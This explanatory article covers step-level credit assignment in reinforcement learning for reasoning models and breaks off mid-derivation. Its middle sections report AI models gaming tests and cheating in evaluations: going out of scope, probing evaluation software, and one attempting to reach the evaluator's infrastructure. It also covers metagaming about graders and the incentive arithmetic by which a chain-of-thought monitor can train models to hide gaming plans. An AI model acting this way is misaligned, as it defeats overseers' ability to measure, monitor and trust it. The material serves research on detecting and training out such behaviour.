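# Step-level credit assignment for training out undesired reasoning patterns

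## What step-level credit assignment is

Step-level credit assignment means deciding which parts of a language model's written reasoning deserve reward or blame for how an attempt turned out. It is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but developers usually score only the answer, so a single score applies to what may be thousands of words. Step-level methods divide the credit among parts of the working, which lets training make one sentence more likely and the next less likely. Researchers built most of these methods to make models better at mathematics and programming. The methods can also target reasoning that developers don't want, such as false inferences, padding, excuses for doing something unsafe,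 or plans to game a test.

### Tokens, steps and the policy gradient

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and randomly draws one token according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The text so far is the state $s_t$, and the next token is the action $a_t$. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout $\tau$.

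The chain of thought is the reasoning text that comes before the final answer or action. A step is a unit of that text that can be scored on its own, usually a sentence, a paragraph, or one turn of an agent (a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line and sees the results). *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) treats steps as consecutive blocks of tokens that together make up the whole text. The mathematics works for any such division, so researchers can choose where the boundaries fall.

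Training tries to raise the average reward over the rollouts that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

The awkward part is that $\theta$ affects this average only through the probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ of each rollout. The reward itself may come from a program that compares the answer with a key, and nobody can differentiate that. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way around the problem. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of the average is itself an average over rollouts, and the log-probability of a rollout breaks up into a sum over its tokens:

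$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. One estimates it by sampling rollouts, scoring them and averaging. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update for a single token as multiplying the gradient of the token's log-probability by a number $\Psi_t$ and moving $\theta$ in proportion to the result. The gradient points in the direction that makes the token more likely. Credit assignment is the choice of $\Psi_t$, which sets how far $\theta$ moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $\Psi_t$ is negative.

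The raw reward is a poor choice. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, no update ever pushes a token down directly, and the estimate is very noisy. The usual choice is the advantage, which measures how much better an action did than the policy's average from the same point:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the average reward if the policy continues from this point, and $Q$ is the average if it first takes action $a_t$. Suppose that a quarter of all continuations from the middle of some solution reach the right answer, and that three quarters do after one particular next sentence. That sentence has an advantage of $0.75-0.25=+0.5$. A sentence that doesn't change the chance of reaching the right answer has an advantage of zero, even if it is true. Subtracting $V$ makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it, because $V$ is fixed before the model samples the token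 and so contributes nothing to the gradient on average.

What a single update does to the probabilities matters later, when the goal is to get rid of something. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) writes out the change in each logit $z_j$ after the model has drawn token $y_t$, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_j=\eta A\,\big(\mathbb{1}_{\{j=y_t\}}-\pi_\theta(j\mid x)\big)$$

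If a token has probability 0.6 and its two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, penalizing the token with $A=-0.58$ lowers its logit by $0.232\eta$ and raises the alternatives' logits by $0.174\eta$ and $0.058\eta$. A penalty therefore doesn't specify what should replace the token. The weight goes mostly to whatever the model was next most likely to write, which may well be a synonym.

### One advantage for the whole answer

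Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it at every token. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a value for each token from a reward that usually arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

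$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer receives this same number. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither separates good steps from bad ones.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, the formula has only two possible values for each question, as Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, write out. With $\mu$ for the share of correct answers,

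$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}}$$

Suppose a model answers the same question 8 times and gets it right twice. Then $\mu=0.25$, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Say the question asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19, which is 100. One wrong answer reads, "There are ten numbers. They make five pairs. Each pair adds up to 20. Five times 20 is 110." Only the last step is wrong, but GRPO discourages all four equally, with an advantage of $-0.58$. One correct answer reads, "The sum must be somewhere near 100. Test questions like this usually come out round. So it is 100." GRPO reinforces every token of that answer with an advantage of $+1.73$, including the sentence about test questions, which is the sort of reasoning a developer might want to train out.

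This happens because GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline at every position, even though the mean estimates $V$ at the very start, before the model has written anything. By the time the model writes "five times 20", its chances are much better than one in four, but the baseline is still the same.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and had a language model judge each step. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would still have been rewarded. In solutions with an incorrect answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalized. Half of the 388 correct solutions contained at least one wrong step. These figures depend on the judge's accuracy, and it probably missed some errors, since it passed every step in 18 solutions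 that got the answer wrong. *FAPO* (2025) found that a somewhat lower share of correct rollouts, 20–40% across several models, reached the answer by flawed reasoning.

The policy gradient in GRPO averages over rollouts, so accidental errors in step-level credit cancel out when there are enough of them. A sound step that happened to precede a slip also appears in answers without the slip, and if it makes no difference to the result, the updates for and against it sum to roughly zero. A false step that lowers the chance of success is discouraged on average, even though it sometimes appears in correct answers. Consistent with this, *FAPO* found that flawed reasoning behind correct answers was most common early in training and became much rarer later, though it never disappeared. For steps like these, coarse credit makes training take more time and computing power. But if guessing round numbers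 raises the share of correct answers, the sentence about round numbers has a positive true advantage, and more rollouts or a better estimate of $V$ would only reinforce it.

In GRPO, if all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. With a success rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, or about 92% of the time for a question that the model gets right once in a hundred tries and attempts 8 times. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, every sample failed on 45.6% of the MATH training problems and 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of GRPO reduced these only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The original GRPO objective also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so padding a wrong answer reduces the penalty on each token. A wrong answer of 2,000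 tokens takes half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000. Han and colleagues use a common variant that weights all tokens in the group equally.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and levels of credit

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. A process reward is given for individual steps, often by a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. Outcome rewards are hard to dispute when a program can check the answer, but they don't determine how much credit each step should get. Process rewards are more detailed but easier to get wrong.

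*DeepSeekMath* includes a process version of GRPO. A process reward model scores every step, the scores are normalized across the group, and each token gets the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. For example, if four steps have normalized scores of $+1,+1,-1,-1$, the first step ends up with 0, the second with $-1$, the third with $-2$ and the last with $-1$. The second step scored well but is still penalized because of the steps after it. That is defensible only if the second step led the model into the error. So besides scoring every step, one has to decide how each score affects the credit given to neighboring steps.

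There is also some disagreement about what a step score measures. Zhang (2026) argues in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* that process reward models are a form of credit assignment, since they break the final reward into contributions from the steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes process reward models, which estimate whether reasoning steps are sound, from value functions, which estimate how much reward remains to be had from a given point. The textbook's distinction is safer here because a step can be sound but irrelevant, or unsound but decisive, like the remark about test questions. Removing a pattern also requires knowing whether a step is an instance of it, which neither kind of score was designed to measure.

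Process rewards can also introduce faults. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared reward schemes in small models and found that models trained on process rewards alone deviated most from the reference solutions in number of reasoning steps, using too many. The comparison used only 45 questions, so this is weak evidence.

Training can assign credit at several levels. Episode-level credit gives the whole rollout one number, as in GRPO. Turn-level credit gives each of an agent's actions its own number, so choosing the wrong file to edit can be penalized more than formatting a message badly. Finer levels are the sentence or paragraph, which most work on mathematical reasoning scores, and the single token. An agent needs credit both for each turn and for the words within it, to identify which ones mattered. Finer units let training aim more narrowly, but they usually take more work to score,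 and Zhang points out that they don't necessarily identify causes more accurately.

How much the level matters depends on the length of the rollout. Zhang gives these typical ranges:

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 steps |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ | 20–100 steps |
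| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ | 20–100+ turns |
| OSWorld (operating a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100+ turns |

A single reward is a crude but workable signal for a 500-token answer, but over half a million tokens it gives almost no guidance on any single decision. Zhang cites RAGEN, a project in which agents trained on episode-level rewards ended up repeating the same safe actions. Zhang suggests in one place that the signal per action is about 100 times weaker over 100 turns, but warns in another that no such multiplier holds in general. The warning looks right, since the noise also depends on how the actions correlate and on the baseline.

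Researchers have proposed many credit assignment methods. Zhang's survey covers work from January 2024 to July 31, 2026, and includes 69 of the 92 papers its search found. Of these, 56 propose a credit assignment method and 13 cover closely related techniques. An earlier version listed 47. Of the 56 methods, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or for both, and 4 are for groups of agents. Zhang also checked what a fixed subset of 42 papers reported, and found that only 1 of the 15 reasoning papers and 9 of the other 27 gave results from repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs, so a gain of a point or two in this literature may be due to chance.

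### Preference pairs, monitors and reward hacking

Not all training on step-level judgments uses the policy gradient. Preference optimization starts from pairs of texts, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one pair is

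$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient pushes every token of the rejected text down with the same weight. If the two texts are whole answers, this is GRPO's problem again. If they share a beginning and differ in one step, the shared part cancels and the comparison falls on what follows. Standard DPO also draws its pairs from the model as it was before training, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* compared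 an offline and an online version of another method, fine-tuning on correct answers only, and found them about equal early on and the online version clearly ahead later.

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the designers did not intend, and it is a constant risk when the reward comes from a learned judge. When Agrawal and colleagues trained directly on the combined scores of a process reward model, the scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Xie and colleagues describe a similar case with rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to grade an answer. After the model was trained on one rubric score per answer, it looped through self-corrections in 48.1% of rollouts on AIME 2025, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the rubric rewarding visible effort. The looping rate is weak evidence for that explanation, because by the same criteria the model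 looped in 56.8% of rollouts before any training. The number of self-correcting phrases per answer is better evidence, since it rose from 0.9 to 25.4.

A monitor is a model or rule that reads a rollout and flags unwanted behavior. Developers can use it only to observe, or they can turn its flags into a training penalty. The penalty makes the policy gradient strengthen whatever reduces the number of flags. This can be giving up the behavior or obfuscation, in which the behavior continues but the chain of thought no longer reveals it to the monitor.

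### Two aims

Step-level credit can serve two aims, the first of which is better answers. Han and colleagues, who do not penalize steps before the first mistake, report results 7% better than GRPO's across 12 test settings. Xie and colleagues gained 3.57 points over the strongest rival method on six mathematics benchmarks by scoring rubric items step by step. With this aim, the final answer serves as a check on the whole procedure, because bad step scores will usually lower accuracy on new problems and somebody will notice.

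The other aim is to remove an unwanted pattern from the reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) targets wordiness by adding step rewards to the GRPO advantage, so that training favors shorter reasoning while still rewarding correctness. Wordiness is easier to handle than plans to game a test, because counting tokens measures it. The outcome reward may have taught the model to make such plans, so the developer has to define that pattern independently of the reward. Accuracy can't show whether training removed the pattern, so the developer also needs another way to check.

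## Choosing the pattern to remove and working out what it earns

While a developer tries to remove a reasoning pattern, the outcome reward continues to reinforce patterns that raise it and discourage patterns that lower it. It does little to counteract a penalty on a pattern that doesn't affect it, but if the pattern raises the reward, training can lead the model to keep the pattern and hide it. It therefore makes sense to find out how a pattern affects the reward before choosing a method to remove it.

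### From false steps to gamed tests

False steps usually lower the reward. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) reports a hand check of 48 wrong attempts by models that answer questions by writing database queries. Thirty did not earn the reward, but the other 18 did and failed only on another copy of the database. Attempts with an unnecessary filter on status earned the reward in 5 of 6 cases, while those that looked for a category in the wrong columns or invented a value earned it in none of 7. The counts are small, but they are a reason to assess each kind of error separately rather than treat "false steps" as one group.

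Padding costs almost nothing under a reward that ignores length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured it by cutting correct chains of thought short after each step and making the model answer at once. If $k^\star$ is the first step after which the answer is right, and $N$ is the number of steps, the redundancy is

$$\rho=1-\frac{k^\star}{N}$$

A 20-step solution that already gives the right answer after step 4 has a redundancy of 80%. Average redundancy for four models on two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 61% to 93%. These figures are probably too high, because an early lucky guess counts as having the answer. When a different model answered from the same partial reasoning, the range was 31% to 60%. Zhai and colleagues also prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under such a reward, which is why developers add length penalties.

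Results in programming are similar. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, had a model write its solution from only the first half of a stored chain of thought, and found no statistically significant loss of correctness. But padding lowers reward when it runs into a token limit. *APR* (2026) describes a small model that kept adding redundant text and ran out of tokens before giving its answer.

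Mixing languages also makes little difference, and may even help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces the mixing of English and Chinese to reinforcement learning, and reports that holding a model to one language lowered its accuracy on a set of competition problems. In *x1* (2026), the net benefit on one multilingual benchmark was practically the same for samples with more mixing (0.26%) and less mixing (0.21%). Comparing mixed with unmixed rollouts can mislead, though. According to *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), reasoning models drift from the requested language more as tasks get harder, and harder tasks get less reward anyway. It is better to change the pattern and keep the problems the same.

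It is harder to tell whether an unjustified leap to a right answer increases the reward. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes solutions that go wrong or lose the thread and then suddenly state the correct result. An outcome reward gives these Miracle Steps full credit. When the researchers had the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed but correct solutions. They suspect that the model had partly memorized the answers. The leap adds no reward if a sound derivation would also have succeeded, but if the derivation had already failed, the solution is rewarded only because of the leap, and training will favor it.

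Gaming a test raises the reward whenever honest work would have failed. In an audit included in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, a judge model flagged 24 of 500 passing runs on a benchmark of command-line tasks as reward hacking. These runs came from 10 of the 89 tasks. In four runs the agent downloaded the benchmark's own solution and still carried out the procedure itself, but it succeeded only because of what it had found. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that cheating can depend heavily on whether honest work can succeed. Beam left the authorized scope of a hacking exercise in 0 of 5 runs when it could solve the exercise within that scope, and in 4 of 5 when leaving was the only way to finish.

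The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for such behavior in cybersecurity evaluations in which models must find a hidden string while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

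In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI checks transcripts by hand and believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Its figures therefore measure how often models try to cheat, not what cheating earned them in training.

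### Reasoning about the grader

A model can reason about how somebody will score its work without gaming anything. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI call this metagaming and define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside the narrative of the scenario. They tracked it through part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as intended, the share of samples in which it remarked on being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of that kind. Metagaming more broadly also rose on hard engineering tasks.

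The increase depended on incentives. In one version of a test, the model read that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in another it read that scoring below the threshold would do so. Remarks about being evaluated rose significantly only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased in an environment where reasoning length stayed about the same.

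It is less certain whether metagaming itself earns reward. Metagaming increased during reinforcement learning, and the model searched its environment for a grader more often, as one would expect if metagaming earned reward. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training. If metagaming did earn reward, it may have done so mainly by helping the model work out what a task required.

There is better evidence that the model came to act on its beliefs about graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preference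 the model follows. Across checkpoints from o3's training, the gap in favor of the grader tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed small.

Metagaming is also hard to measure once training starts to suppress it. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the late checkpoint and the released o3, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

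### A definition that two labelers would apply alike

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026), objects that "the narrative of the scenario" has no clear boundary, because a model sees only text and has to guess where it came from. One of the OpenAI post's authors replied that some cases are clear, such as a model worrying about a monitor that the task never mentions, but agreed that the concept was loose. A loose definition is a problem for training because two people applying it will label different steps, and the model will get inconsistent credit for the same reasoning.

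Researchers measure agreement between labelers with statistics such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Huang and colleagues developed six categories of reasoning behavior over four rounds. Three people then labeled 92 new segments and reached 0.79 on a related measure. When two of them labeled the main sample of 3,943 segments, they agreed on 68.6%, for a kappa of 0.57. A small trial can make a definition look more reliable than it is. It also helps to settle where each step begins and ends before labeling. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), all annotators worked from the same division into steps, labeled independently, and then discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. Their agreement was above 0.8.

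Narrow yes-or-no questions seem to work better than broad ratings. The judge model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives two yes-or-no labels and quotes its evidence for each, and it agreed with a human on 47 of 50 chains of thought. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares two judges that often disagreed about one model. In about 95% of the disagreements, the model had written about its persona or the task without referring to evaluation. Adding one line to the definition specifying whether such text counts would settle nearly all of these disagreements.

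The definition also has to separate mentioning an idea from acting on it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found that some sentences labeled as hacking only discussed a hack, or came just before the model rejected it. Under their stricter rule, a sentence counts as hacking if it proposes, plans, justifies or carries out the hack, even reluctantly, as in "This is a hack, but it might work." Rejecting the hack doesn't count, and neither does noting that the tests contradict each other. The judge uses the surrounding text only to work out what the sentence refers to. Under a companion rule for sentences that decline to hack, the same sentence must get the same label whatever the model does next.

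That consistency matters for training, because a penalty for every mention would also discourage the model from writing "that would be cheating." But labels on sentences can't establish what the model did, so Meek and colleagues have a separate judge label each code edit. The two labels can easily disagree. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then either refrain or go ahead, and often the chain of thought contained no reasoning about the cheating.

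For actions, failed attempts are the hardest to classify. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt even if something blocked it, and never requires stated reasoning, because models reveal very different amounts of it. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) instructs its judge to pass an agent that did not achieve the reward. *Incident-Arena* (2026) avoids the choice by recording attempts, exploits and successful exploits separately. This seems best here, since a developer wants to remove the attempts but needs the successes to calculate what gaming earns. Where the loophole is known, the test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) doesn't require reading the reasoning. A response counts as a hack if it earns the reward with the loophole in place and loses it when the loophole is removed.

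### The incentive arithmetic

Suppose honest work on some coding tasks earns a reward of 0.5 on average and gaming the tests earns 1. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever the model has written down a plan to game the tests. Gaming the tests without writing down the plan earns $q$ on average.

| What the model does | Average reward | In the example |
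|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | $h$ | 0.5 |
| Games the tests, plan written down | $g-c$ | $1-0.8=0.2$ |
| Games the tests, plan unwritten | $q$ | 0.9 or 0.3 |

If $q$ is 0.9, hiding the plan pays best. If $q$ is 0.3, perhaps because the hack is complicated and the model usually botches it without notes, honest work pays best. In general, hiding pays best when

$$q>\max(h,\;g-c)$$

and honest work pays best when $h>\max(q,\,g-c)$. The penalty $c$ must exceed $g-h$, here 0.5, before honest work beats open gaming. Beyond that, a larger penalty achieves nothing, because $c$ plays no part in the comparison between $q$ and $h$. The developer has to lower $q$ or raise $h$.

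We can write $q=sg$, where $s$ is the fraction of gaming's payoff that remains when the model doesn't write down its plan. Hidden gaming then earns more than honest work if $s>h/g$, where $h/g$ is 0.5 in the example. For a simple trick like deleting a failing test, $s$ is probably close to 1. It is lower when the reasoning is load-bearing, meaning the model needs to write it out to do the task.

The value of $h$ depends on the tasks. Meek and colleagues used tasks whose tests no correct program can pass, so honest work earns no reward and training favors hiding whenever $q$ is above zero. Developers can raise $h$ by removing such tasks from training or by rewarding an honest report of failure.

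Repairing the reward lowers $g$ and $q$ together. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* gives figures for a reward in a project called AgentTune. On 360 yes-or-no questions, correct queries earned 3.10, while padding the query with an always-true condition and always answering "yes" earned 2.45. This trick takes no skill, so any model whose honest attempts averaged less than 2.45 would still have earned more by using it. After a patch and an additional reward for matching results, correct queries earned 5.10 and the trick earned 1.20.

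### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real monitors miss things and raise false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags open gaming with probability $d$, hidden gaming with probability $a$ and honest work with probability $f$. Hiding then beats honest work when

$$q-h>(a-f)\,c$$

If the monitor reads only the chain of thought, and the text around a hidden hack looks like honest reasoning, then $a=f$ and the penalty still cancels out. A monitor that also checks the code can make $a$ larger than $f$. With $q=0.9$ and the other figures as before, it would have to flag hidden gaming more than 50 percentage points more often than honest work to make the gaming earn less. A weak monitor doesn't stop even open gaming. If $d=0.5$ and there are no false alarms, gaming with a written plan earns $1-0.4=0.6$, more than honest work does.

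The arithmetic also assumes that the model finds the best option, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries. If 1% of rollouts involve hidden gaming, only about 8% of groups of 8 will contain one. If another 40% involve open gaming and 59% honest work, the average reward is about 0.38. Hidden gaming, with a reward of 0.9, then has an advantage of about 0.52, against 0.12 for honest work. Honest work grows faster at first because it is much more common, but with enough training hidden gaming overtakes it. If the model never tries hidden gaming, training may settle on honest work even though hidden gaming would get a higher reward. Experiments on penalized intent try to measure how readily models discover hidden gaming.

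Habits don't closely follow the reward arithmetic either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests automatically, without reasoning about reward. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, nostalgebraist distinguishes such reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward, and argues that reflexes persist even when the context shows they no longer serve a purpose. A model acting on reflex needs no written plan, so it has no plan to hide, and a penalty on plans hardly affects the reflex.

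### Questions to answer before training

1. Can two people apply the definition to new text and mostly agree, including on rejected ideas and failed attempts?
2. On the same tasks, how does the reward change when the developer removes the pattern or closes the loophole?
3. What does honest work earn on the tasks where the pattern appears, and are any of them impossible?
4. How well does the unwanted behavior succeed when the model can't write about it first? Running the model with its reasoning switched off gives a rough estimate of $q$.
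5. Does the model already behave this way without mentioning it, and how often?
6. What can the monitor detect in the actions alone, and how often does it flag honest work?
7. Which measure of the behavior will stay out of training, so that it can still show whether the behavior stopped?

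## Training a model to score reasoning steps

Once a developer has defined a pattern, the next job is to give every step a score. The usual tool is a process reward model, often a language model with a small extra output layer. It reads the problem and the reasoning up to the end of step $t$, and outputs a probability $p_t$ that the step is good. Training it takes a label $y_t$ for each of the $K$ steps, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and minimizes the cross-entropy loss

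$$\mathcal L=-\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[y_t\log p_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The loss has the same form whatever the labels measure, so the labels alone determine what the score means. Authors are often imprecise about what the labels measure. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels a step 1 if it is "correct/useful". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step score as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer.

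A step's correctness doesn't determine how likely it is to lead to a right answer. Mang and colleagues give the example of a model that computes $x=-5$ instead of 5 on a question that asks only for the absolute value of $x$. The step is wrong, but continuations from it can still reach the right answer. Conversely, a correct first step on a problem that the model can hardly ever solve has almost no chance of leading to a right answer.

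### Human labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label GPT-4's solutions to competition mathematics problems one step at a time. The labelers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution. Their instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress. All other steps counted as negative. The scorer then learned to predict the label as a single token after each step.

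The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labeling is expensive, the team mostly chose solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, where a large scorer supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as random selection did.

Lightman and colleagues tested the scorer by using it to choose among many sampled solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on final answers. They didn't train the solver on the scores, so the results don't show how reliable the scores remain once a solver is learning to exploit them.

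They ranked whole solutions by the product of the step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. This product shrinks as solutions get longer. At 0.98 per step, a 20-step solution scores 0.67 and a 100-step solution scores 0.13. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses the lowest step score, which depends much less on length.

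Annotators also need a rule for labeling steps after the first mistake, since these may follow correctly from a false premise. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes an annotation scheme that counts every later step as incorrect. For *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, annotators rewrote the faulty step and let the model continue from the correction. Rewriting takes more work, but it keeps the labels meaningful to the end. It also produces pairs of texts that differ in one step, which suits preference optimization.

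### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labelers with sampling. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) describes the procedure, in which a model completes the solution 10 times from the end of each step, and the step is scored by how many completions reach the right answer. The score estimates $V$, the chance of success from that point, and depends on both the step and the model that writes the completions.

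*Math-Shepherd* reduces the count of successful continuations to a yes-or-no label, so a step passes if at least one continuation succeeds. OmegaPRM (Luo et al., 2024) keeps graded labels and uses a tree search to decide where to sample. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) reproduced OmegaPRM with 16 continuations per estimate.

Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations succeed from just before a step, and 4 of 16 from just after it. The estimated success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25, a change of $-0.5$. The standard error of that change is

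$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{16}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{16}}\approx0.15$$

The true change is therefore probably between $-0.8$ and $-0.2$. The step almost certainly did harm, but we can only roughly estimate how much. Under the yes-or-no rule, the step would still pass because four continuations succeeded. With 16 continuations, even a step that leaves a 5% chance of success passes 56% of the time.

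Most steps change the success rate far less than this one, so their effects are hard to distinguish from noise. Even if the true success rate stays at 0.5 throughout a 100-step trace, about 11 steps will appear to change it by more than 0.3. Measuring a real change of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 continuations at each point.

The number of tokens needed to label a trace grows quickly with its length. For a trace of 20,000 tokens and 100 steps, sampling 16 continuations per step produces 1,600 in total. If they average 10,000 tokens each, labeling the trace takes 16 million tokens, 800 times its own length. With 800 continuations per step, it takes 800 million tokens.

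Random label errors partly cancel out over many traces, so they matter less for training a scorer than for judging a single step. The mismatch between correctness and success remains, so even a scorer trained on a million such labels will pass errors that the completing model usually recovers from. The labels can still be useful. Reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd* scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

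### Rewards implied by a model trained on outcomes

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets step scores without labeling any steps. It builds on a method called ImplicitPRM, which starts from a language model $\pi_\phi$ and a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and defines the score of a whole answer as

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training fits this score to outcome labels $\ell$, which are 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, by minimizing $-\ell\log\sigma(r)-(1-\ell)\log(1-\sigma(r))$. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over tokens, so the score of a step is the part of the sum that comes from the step's tokens.

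The probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all continuations of a partial answer $y_{\le t}$ add up to 1. It follows that the total score up to step $t$ is

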